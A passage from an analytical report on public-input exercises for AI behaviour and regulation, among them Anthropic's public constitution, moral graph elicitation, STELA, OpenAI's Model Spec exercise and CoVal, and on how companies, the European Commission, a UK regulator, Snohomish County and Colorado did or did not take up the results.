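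The public model showed less social bias in all nine areas of another test, including age, race and disability. The relatively large improvement on disability fits a principle in the public's list about accessibility for people with disabilities. But the researchers had no way to measure whether either model followed particular principles, and they compared only one pair of models. There is good evidence that public input can go into training without making a model less capable, but much weaker evidence that the model behaved as the participants wanted.

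About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 seed statements influenced the result, because these made up less than a tenth of the pool. Yet at least four principles in the public constitution closely follow a seed: those on torture and cruelty, threatening behaviour, threats to humanity, and being as helpful as possible. Anthropic's constitution inspired all these seeds except the one on helpfulness, so part of the overlap probably came from the organisers. The differences are more informative. The public's principles emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

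### Asking for the values behind an answer

Voting can show that many people accept a statement without showing whether they understand it the same way. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which hardly anyone could oppose but gives a model almost no guidance. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses this example to argue that developers need something more specific than popular principles.

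Moral graph elicitation begins with a difficult request to a chatbot. The 500 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose among three requests: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants then told an interviewing chatbot, built on GPT-4, what an AI system should consider when it replies.

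If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about the reasons behind it, for example by asking about a choice the person had made or somebody they admired. It then wrote a "values card", which lists what someone with that value pays attention to when making a choice. One card for the abortion request was about whether the chatbot could help the girl find wiser and more experienced people in her life. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied.

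Participants next read three short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In the parenting case, a parent might move from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity. If most people agreed that the parent had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, or "moral graph", had 85 values and 100 arrows.

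To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which counts indirect support. If some people think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value D is wiser than A, then D gains from both judgements. On the abortion request, this method moved a value called "Informed Autonomy" up the ranking as more people took part, while a simple vote count moved it slightly down. Informed Autonomy was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, although it is only one example.

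Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and a similar share thought their value had been placed fairly on the graph. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with comparable samples, and participants rated moral graph elicitation higher on every relevant question. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, cautions that participants had not used a model trained on the graph and would probably be less satisfied once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked.

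Participants rarely disagreed about which values were wiser. According to the institute, only two of 71 possible arrows with enough votes were dropped because participants disagreed about their direction. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers had instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Someone who reads a sympathetic story about a parent discovering the importance of curiosity is likely to agree that the parent has learned something. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have swayed people. To find out how much, they could have shown half of the participants the opposite story, in which a parent learns that a curious child also needs discipline. If those participants also called the parent wiser, the arrow would mostly reflect how the story was written.

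The question also encouraged agreement. The institute expected people to disagree about exactly what a chatbot should say, so it asked more abstractly what the chatbot should take into account. Two people might agree that the girl should talk to someone with more experience, even if one is thinking of a priest and the other of a doctor at an abortion clinic. A developer would still have to decide which of them the chatbot should suggest.

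### Reacting to particular conversations

Google DeepMind's researchers took the opposite approach in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), starting with a chatbot's words and then looking for rules. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants met in separate groups of women, African American people, Latino people and Southeast Asian people. *STELA* was the only one of the four projects in which participants talked to one another.

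Specialists in online abuse suggested themes for each community, and a language model then generated hundreds of conversations on each theme. The researchers selected those that were neither clearly offensive nor clearly harmless. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. When told that the user had worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replied that the user no longer counted as underprivileged. One participant would have preferred it to say that it couldn't tell and refer the user to someone who could.

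The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, including one against assuming anything about users that they haven't said. They then compared these rules with the ones developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how much of each set dealt with four subjects.

| Subject | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
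| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |

Anthropic's public constitution also emphasized impartiality more than the company's own rules did. This agreement is more persuasive than either result alone because the projects were so different. About 1,000 people voted on general rules in Anthropic's project, while 44 people discussed awkward conversations in the other. But both projects took place in the United States within about a year, and the results may differ in other countries.

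Bergman and colleagues note that existential risk never came up in their groups. This is weak evidence of whether participants cared about it, because they had spent the session discussing stereotypes and insults. Anthropic's participants answered a much broader question and had seen a seed statement about threats to humanity, and several of them wrote that AI should not rule or control people. A subject's absence from a set of rules is meaningful only if the task gave people a reason to mention it.

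Discussion added detail that a vote would have missed. For example, participants in the women's groups objected that an answer about the pay gap ignored women who don't want children or can't have them. The researchers wrote the final rules, and four outside experts checked whether they were faithful to what participants had said. The participants themselves did not approve the rules. The researchers also did not train a model on the rules, so nobody knows whether a model that followed them would have satisfied the participants.

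### Ranking answers from a chatbot

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged a larger set of cases. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible answers to each, explained their choice, rated criteria for a good answer and could add criteria of their own.

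OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked answers without reading the Spec, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to it. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

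The 80% figure does not directly measure public support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may sometimes have matched participants' because it had learned what people tend to like, even where the Spec was vague. OpenAI could have checked this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement had stayed near 80%, the Spec would have contributed little to it.

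People could also rank only the answers they saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Rankings can't reveal such differences when all the candidate answers are similar. For example, someone who wants a blunt reply can't show this by ranking four polite ones. The study found that asking a model for deliberately different answers helped considerably. OpenAI did something similar by generating answers from several points of view, although it still relied on a model to simulate those views.

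Turning the rankings into new rules was the hardest step. OpenAI tried two methods. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading people's responses, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as people's concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group. Staff reviewed the proposals, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

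Participants judged each answer without considering what would happen if a model gave it to millions of people. Someone might reasonably accept a persuasive political message in one conversation but object to a company producing such messages on a vast scale. OpenAI gave this limitation as one reason for seeking more deliberation and expert advice before making larger changes.

### Criteria that contradict each other

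In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used the same participants and requests but focused on the participants' criteria. It includes about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (an answer should avoid it) to 10 (an answer should do it).

In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured both "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded the manager. It would be difficult for a chatbot to do both. Ranking the answers would have hidden this conflict, because the top answer might have won for either reason.

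The researchers also released a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request. The criteria for the manager's request were to warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. This list left out the moral objection and the neutral tone. It is easier for a developer to use, but it no longer shows the disagreement about whether a chatbot should tell users they are wrong.

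Combining the full set of criteria into a single score requires another choice. If n people rated a criterion, its weight is

weight = average rating × ⁴√n

The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 has the same weight. Participants did not see one another's additions, so nobody else could disagree with that criterion. With a square root, the criterion rated by 16 people would have a weight of 20, and the other would stay at 10.

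Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When these people compared two new answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching about 75% of the comparisons. One would expect this if the criteria captured something many people wanted while individuals still disagreed.

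### Principles and cases

In Anthropic's exercise, the median statement had a polarisation index of 0.25. The index is 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agree and disagree, so a score of 0.25 could mean that 87.5% agreed and 12.5% disagreed. Huang and colleagues conclude that Americans broadly agree about how chatbots should behave, but many of the statements may instead have been too general to divide people. OpenAI found the largest gaps between the public and its own rules when people looked at particular answers about politics and sex, which suggests that some disagreements appear only when people see an example.

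Huang and colleagues acknowledge that general principles also leave the model to resolve conflicts between them. Under the public constitution, answers should reflect "all sides of a situation" and be "grounded in facts". These principles conflicted when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, and the model trained on them explained at length why the landing was real. Most participants would probably have approved, but they had never said which principle should take priority.

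General principles are still useful. *C3AI* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which training on a few broad principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles were better for controlling details of behaviour. A developer that mainly wants to prevent cruelty or threats may not need hundreds of cases. Broad principles can also apply to requests that nobody anticipated, and the public can read a list of them in a few minutes.

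Cases are better at showing what people mean. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank applicants, one of whom has a year-long gap in her CV because she was in hospital. "Be fair" could mean ignoring the gap, asking about it or treating it like any other lack of experience. If participants compare three answers and choose the one that ignores the gap, the developer knows what to do about this applicant, but not what participants would want for a gap due to prison, travel or caring for a child. Ten reasons for a gap, ten kinds of job and five countries would make 500 cases, which is more than participants could judge.

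To extend a judgement to new cases, a developer needs to know the reason for it. If people ignored the gap because illness is not the applicant's fault, the same reason applies to caring for a sick parent but perhaps not to a year of travel. If they thought recent experience was irrelevant to the job, that reason applies to both. STELA recorded such reasons in discussion, and OpenAI collected them in writing. Moral graph elicitation also linked each value to the contexts in which it applies, but participants considered only three requests. They were as likely to choose values from another request as values from their own (about 38% in both cases), which suggests that the values could transfer to other requests, but also that they may have been fairly general.

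Another approach is to ask people directly about conflicts between principles. The Collective Intelligence Project began with an open sentence in 2023 and later built a survey on AI agents around trade-offs between values such as convenience, privacy and oversight. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says that asking about trade-offs can reveal which values people put first, although some apparent trade-offs are unnecessary. The English juries put accuracy before explanation for kidney matching but not for criminal justice, so questions about trade-offs also need examples.

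Developers could combine the two forms by starting with cases, drafting a principle from people's reasons, and then showing the same people what the principle would mean in new cases. None of these projects did all of this. Anthropic's participants saw no examples of a model's behaviour, outside experts rather than participants checked STELA's rules, and OpenAI did not show people its final proposals for the Model Spec. CoVal came closest. In that project, 685 of the original participants returned to judge new answers, some of which a model had rewritten to satisfy the group's criteria, but the answers were to requests they had already seen. A stricter test of a rule about CV gaps would give participants a new applicant, such as one who had been in prison, and ask whether they still accepted the answer their rule produced.

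## What developers and regulators did with the results

Even a rule that participants have tested on new cases has no effect until a developer trains a model on it or a regulator enforces it. Uptake, meaning what the developer or regulator does with the results, can take several forms.

Suppose the hiring assembly recommends that employers offer rejected applicants a human review within two weeks. The labour ministry could acknowledge the recommendation by thanking members and publishing their report. It could cite the recommendation in support of a regulation it had already drafted. It could change its decision, such as by adding a right to review that the draft lacked. Or it could reject the recommendation and give its reasons, perhaps that small employers have nobody to do the reviews. A reasoned rejection may serve the public better than a flattering citation, because people can dispute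 the reasons.

The share of recommendations that a recipient adopts is a poor measure of influence. Suppose the ministry adopts 16 of the assembly's 20 recommendations, but 15 of them were already in its draft and would have stayed there. Then

influence = (16 − 15) / 20 = 5%

although the adoption rate is 80%. A ministry that adopted only six recommendations, none of which it had planned, would have an adoption rate of 30% and an influence of 30% too. Outsiders can make this calculation only if the ministry published its draft before the assembly met.

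### What OpenAI did with two exercises

Before the 2023 wiki survey, OpenAI agreed to be what the Collective Intelligence Project called a "committed audience", meaning it would talk with some of the participants and consider and respond to the results. The project's report made six recommendations and printed OpenAI's reply of under 250 words.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Monitor AI's effects after release | It was dedicated to understanding them and sharing what it learned |
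| Create evaluations for overreliance | It agreed that the problem needed "more thorough evaluation" |
| Show that companies enforce their usage policies | No direct answer |
| Share data on how people use the models | No commitment to share usage data |
| Help the public understand the technology | It pointed to recent blog posts |
| Create forums for public input | It pointed to its grant programme and its network of outside testers |

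OpenAI's reply on overreliance was the most definite, but it added that its GPT-4 documentation already discussed the risk. The survey may have strengthened the case for work the company knew it needed to do. OpenAI named no test, date or team, so it acknowledged the risk without changing a decision.

The lack of an answer on enforcement matters because OpenAI's policy ruled out high-risk uses in government, including criminal justice, yet the Collective Intelligence Project had pointed to news reports of judges in several countries using ChatGPT to write decisions. An answer would have had to explain what OpenAI did when it found such a case.

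The organisers had built the survey around evaluations, which may help to explain why OpenAI agreed most clearly with the one recommendation that asked for an evaluation. Participants were mainly concerned about oversight and governance, and no test of a model could settle those concerns.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a collective alignment exercise on its own Model Spec and adopted some of the resulting changes. This is the clearest case of public input changing a developer's written rules. OpenAI postponed larger changes because it wanted more deliberation and expert advice first. Changes to the Model Spec affect users only if training makes the models follow them.

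Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which 1,002 people voted, had a small effect on a product. Anthropic used the public's constitution to train only an experimental model, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research, so anyone can trace where that principle came from. In the published studies, neither Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph nor the STELA rules were used in a product.

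### Meta and its partners

Meta used its 2024 forum mainly to support a plan it already had, since it asked participants about personalised AI and then concluded that the public supported that vision.

Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 considered features that companies could build, such as an approval step before an agent completes a payment. In its account of the forum, last updated in March 2026, Meta calls the exercise a possible "blueprint" for further collaboration and lists what participants wanted, but mentions no change to a product or policy. Four months is a short time to redesign an agent. Companies also often change products without explaining why, so if an agent from one of the six companies does start asking for approval, outsiders will not know whether the forum or legal advice prompted the change.

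Having six recipients probably makes a response less likely. Meta can leave the findings about money to PayPal, and PayPal can leave the ones about disclosure to Microsoft. Each company could have agreed beforehand to publish which findings it would and would not act on.

### The European Commission and the Belgian presidency

The virtual worlds panel finished in April 2023, and in July the Commission published a communication, a policy statement that does not itself make law, on virtual worlds and "Web 4.0". According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission acknowledged the panel but largely kept the panel's input separate, using the recommendations only to refer to particular points or to reinforce its own arguments. The communication's vision followed the EU's existing Digital Decade programme, which prioritises skills, business, infrastructure and governance.

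The Commission cited the panel in support of an existing plan, but that doesn't prove the panel had no effect. Where the two agreed, nobody can tell which was responsible for a sentence in the final text. Influence would be easiest to detect where the panel asked for more than the Commission was inclined to give, as in its one recommendation for binding legislation. The Commission had been holding workshops on the subject since 2021, mainly with companies and academics, and it issued the communication less than three months after the panel's last session. That was probably too little time for officials to rethink the policy, although they could still quote the panel.

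Belgium's panel on AI had a vaguer purpose. It was meant to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which national leaders adopted in June 2024, two months after the panel's last session. A foreign ministry official guaranteed that the members' work would go to "the political level". Belgium was one of 27 countries with a say in the agenda. The organisers also described the panel as a message to both society and politicians.

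The promise that the panel would inspire the agenda is easy to keep, because no wording in the agenda could show that it hadn't. A government would be taking a risk if it promised to argue for three of the panel's ideas and report how other countries responded.

The Commission's use of its panel suggests that an institution may have reason to ignore citizens even after steering them. It can quote the recommendations that suit it and pass over the rest.

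### A regulator's guidance on explaining decisions

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, used the English juries of 2019 as part of its research for guidance it was already preparing on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. It published the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, in May 2020.

Under the guidance, organisations should choose what to explain according to the context, including the sector, the urgency of the decision and its effect on the person. The sector matters because people may want to know different things about a decision in criminal justice than about one in health care. The 36 jurors' votes had shown nearly the same thing. The regulator had also consulted companies, which could have told it something similar, so both the juries and the companies probably influenced the guidance.

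The regulator could not adopt everything the jurors preferred. Most of them would have accepted a stroke diagnosis without an explanation if it was more accurate, but data protection law requires some transparency in every field. The guidance is not a binding code, but the juries are among the few exercises whose main finding was included in a document that employers and hospitals use.

### Snohomish County

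The civic assembly in Snohomish County wrote its recommendations for the county council, which made only a weak commitment to act on them. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, an editorial published before the assembly met, members would draft recommendations for the council to consider. Afterwards, council members told KNKX that they planned to take the 35 recommendations seriously and would consider adopting them into law. One of them, Jared Mead, expected some ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others "awesome". Some assembly members left doubting the county's commitment.

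A group from the assembly was due to present the report on 8 July. A few days later, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognised the assembly's work. In November, Mead and his fellow sponsor Nate Nehring were among the speakers at an event about the assembly. New America's announcement described the recommendations but did not mention that any had been adopted. Five months is too short a time to conclude that the council will do no more than acknowledge the results.

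Nothing in the reporting shows that the pause on new data centres was a response to members' concerns about the environment, though it may have been. Richmond reported the pause on 25 June, about two weeks before the presentation, but Mead had watched the assembly vote and may already have known what members thought. Residents also had other ways to complain about data centres.

The council can pass laws, but the county executive's departments run the AI tools. The executive had kept its staff away from the assembly, so the people who would have to set up an appeals procedure had no part in discussing one. The council could ask the executive to reply to each recommendation in writing, with a cost estimate.

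### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

The Act that Stanford's participants discussed in October 2025 never took effect. Langehennig reports in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation* that Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly in May 2024 and within a year was supporting a federal pause on state AI laws. Legislators tried to agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025. The Kiowa County Press reported that the deal fell through when the technology industry objected, so legislators postponed the Act's start date from February to June 2026.

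The poll was timely, because a working group began preparing a replacement framework for the governor in the same month. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* describes the group's members as organisations representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, users of the technology and companies. They agreed unanimously in March 2026, although Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, said in KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) that the votes in favour came with "many caveats".

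Colorado was under pressure over its Act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a presidential executive order had singled out the Act for criticism and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, the Senate gave it final approval on 12 May by 34 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The original Act required organisations that use AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The new law, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, describes as narrower, relies more on informing people. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), its main provisions from 1 January 2027 are:

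- Developers must give the organisations that use their systems documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations.
- Those organisations must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system.
- After a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's part in it in plain language.
- People can ask to correct wrong personal data and can request a meaningful human review.
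- Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to put a violation right.

The poll had no visible influence on any of this. Neither news account of the working group mentions it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses who testified when a Senate committee considered the bill on 5 May. Of these, 21 spoke for organisations, and none were from Stanford. The poll could still have had an unseen influence, because the committee also received written testimony and a legislator could have read the results without citing them. Some of the law's provisions, such as notice and human review, resemble what people ask for in other exercises, but this is weak evidence of influence because consumer groups had wanted the same things for years.

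Organised interests have had an easier time. The attorney general's office must write rules on what people are told after an unfavourable decision, and it published an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, acknowledged that the draft contained several constructive revisions in response to comments submitted a month earlier. Businesses had asked for more time to comply. The office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw found too vague to plan around. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October.

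The Chamber got some of what it wanted and a definite answer on the rest. Its staff could read each draft and respond with objections, whereas Stanford's poll of 254 people had ended a year earlier. If the lab or some of the participants had submitted the results as a comment on the draft rules, the office would at least have received them.

### Whether specific questions lead to more uptake

The table compares the exercises with the clearest recipients.

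| Exercise | Was the question tied to a decision? | What had the recipient undertaken to do? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English juries, 2019 | Yes, guidance in preparation | Use them in its research | Main finding appears in the guidance |
| OpenAI wiki survey, 2023 | Partly, future evaluations | Consider and respond | Acknowledgement and one clear agreement |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Yes, principles for training | Train an experimental model | One principle added for Claude 3 |
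| Virtual worlds panel, 2023 | Yes, a policy communication | Receive the recommendations | Cited in support of existing plans |
| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | Loosely, a five-year agenda | Pass the results on | Acknowledgement |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Yes, a text open to revision | Consider changes to its rules | Some rules changed |
| Colorado poll, 2025 | Yes, proposals in an Act | No known promise | No visible response |
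| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Yes, product choices | No known promise | Praise, but no announced change |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | Partly, the county's use of AI | Consider the recommendations | Acknowledgement so far |

Asking a specific question seems to make it possible, but not likely, that developers or regulators will use the results. In all three exercises that probably changed something, the question was tied to a text that somebody was writing or revising. Colorado's poll and the Industry-Wide Forum also had specific questions, but neither has produced a known change.

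Timing does not explain the difference either. Stanford's poll took place as the working group began negotiating, while Anthropic had no deadline. Good timing probably helps only when decision-makers are expecting the results.

Political will is a more promising explanation if it means willingness to use public input. Colorado's legislators were eager to change their law and did so in two weeks. But they needed a compromise that technology companies, hospitals and consumer groups would all support, and a poll could not get those groups to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic could change their own rules without negotiating with anyone.

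The promise OpenAI made beforehand in 2023 secured a public reply, which the participants in Colorado never got, but the reply changed little. The British regulator, and OpenAI in 2025, had a stronger motive to use the results because they had asked for them to finish documents of their own. That explanation fits the cases better than one based only on how specific the results were.

Nine exercises are too few to separate these explanations, particularly because the recipients that most wanted public input also asked the most usable questions. The changes were small, too. A company loses much less by adding a principle on disability rights than by giving up a product, so the same question might have had no effect if acting on the answer had meant a large loss.

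Many other exercises had no recipient with the power to act on their results. The Norwegian polls were research, nobody had built the electricity system that the Brussels jury considered, and the Swiss assembly addressed its proposals to policymakers in general. It would be unfair to count these as failures to use the results, though members may have wondered who would read their work.

### Usable answers and the freedom to say no

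Recipients have good reasons to ask for answers they can use. A county official cannot act on a demand to stop AI research, and participants who spend a weekend writing one have less time for recommendations the county could carry out. Participants also usually want their work to have an effect.

High uptake can be misleading because the recipient may have asked only about changes it was willing to make. For example, two ministries might each ask an assembly ten questions. One asks only about the wording of notices to applicants and adopts all ten answers. The other includes five questions about whether to ban certain software and adopts six answers, including one ban. The first ministry has the higher uptake, even though the second let the public decide something more important.

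Organisers can also remove an objection before whoever receives the results has to respond to it. Moderators had screened out the wiki survey's call to give up AI altogether, so OpenAI never had to explain why it disagreed. In Snohomish, Hillary Moralez told KNKX that she had gone in hoping to stop everything, "which I understand is completely not an option". The county could not stop all AI, but it could have switched off its own licence plate cameras or its emergency call assistant. If she came to believe even this was impossible, the assembly's question about how the county should use AI may have been part of the reason.

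A better process would produce usable recommendations and test the premise of the question separately. The hiring assembly could write its recommendations, then vote on whether employers should use software to reject applicants at all. The ministry would promise beforehand to respond to both. If 38 of 100 members voted for a ban, the ministry would not have to impose one, but it would have to explain why it preferred regulation, and employers who objected to the regulation would learn how many people wanted something stricter. The vote would take a few minutes, but members would first need to hear the case for a ban.

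The promise should also be more demanding than OpenAI's in 2023, since a few general paragraphs can easily satisfy a commitment to respond. The ministry could agree to state, within three months, whether it accepts, amends or rejects each recommendation, with its reasons and the name of the official responsible. This would stop it from quietly ignoring good ideas, though it could still reject them.

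### A citizens' track in global AI governance

International bodies are even harder to hold to account than a county council, because no single government is responsible for what they decide. Several organisations have launched a campaign to give the public a regular place in these bodies' discussions. In *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, sets out the aim of putting community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance".

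The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, with events in Geneva. At the end of that month it issued recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and others. In September it began designing a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies.

A permanent track would address a weakness of the organisation's 2023 People's Panel, whose members attended events alongside the AI Safety Summit but not the summit itself. If delegates knew that public recommendations would come up at every Dialogue, they could prepare answers. Participants could then ask at the next Dialogue what had happened to their previous recommendations, a second chance like the one business groups had in Colorado.

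The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot make binding rules, so the most it can offer is a response. With so many governments taking part, each could leave even the response to the others, as could each of the six companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum. The track would be stronger if a few governments volunteered to reply for themselves on matters they control, such as the AI their welfare offices buy.

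A single toolkit could also give communities in dozens of countries the same frame. Its designers could guard against this by offering several ways to present the subject and asking each community to record which one it used.

Some of the campaign's supporters organise deliberations for a living. One is Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the Belgian and virtual worlds panels and had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology. Its experience would be useful to a citizens' track, but it stands to gain from more events whether or not anyone acts on the results. Funders could reduce that conflict of interest by paying someone else to check, a year after each assembly, what the recipients had done with the results.
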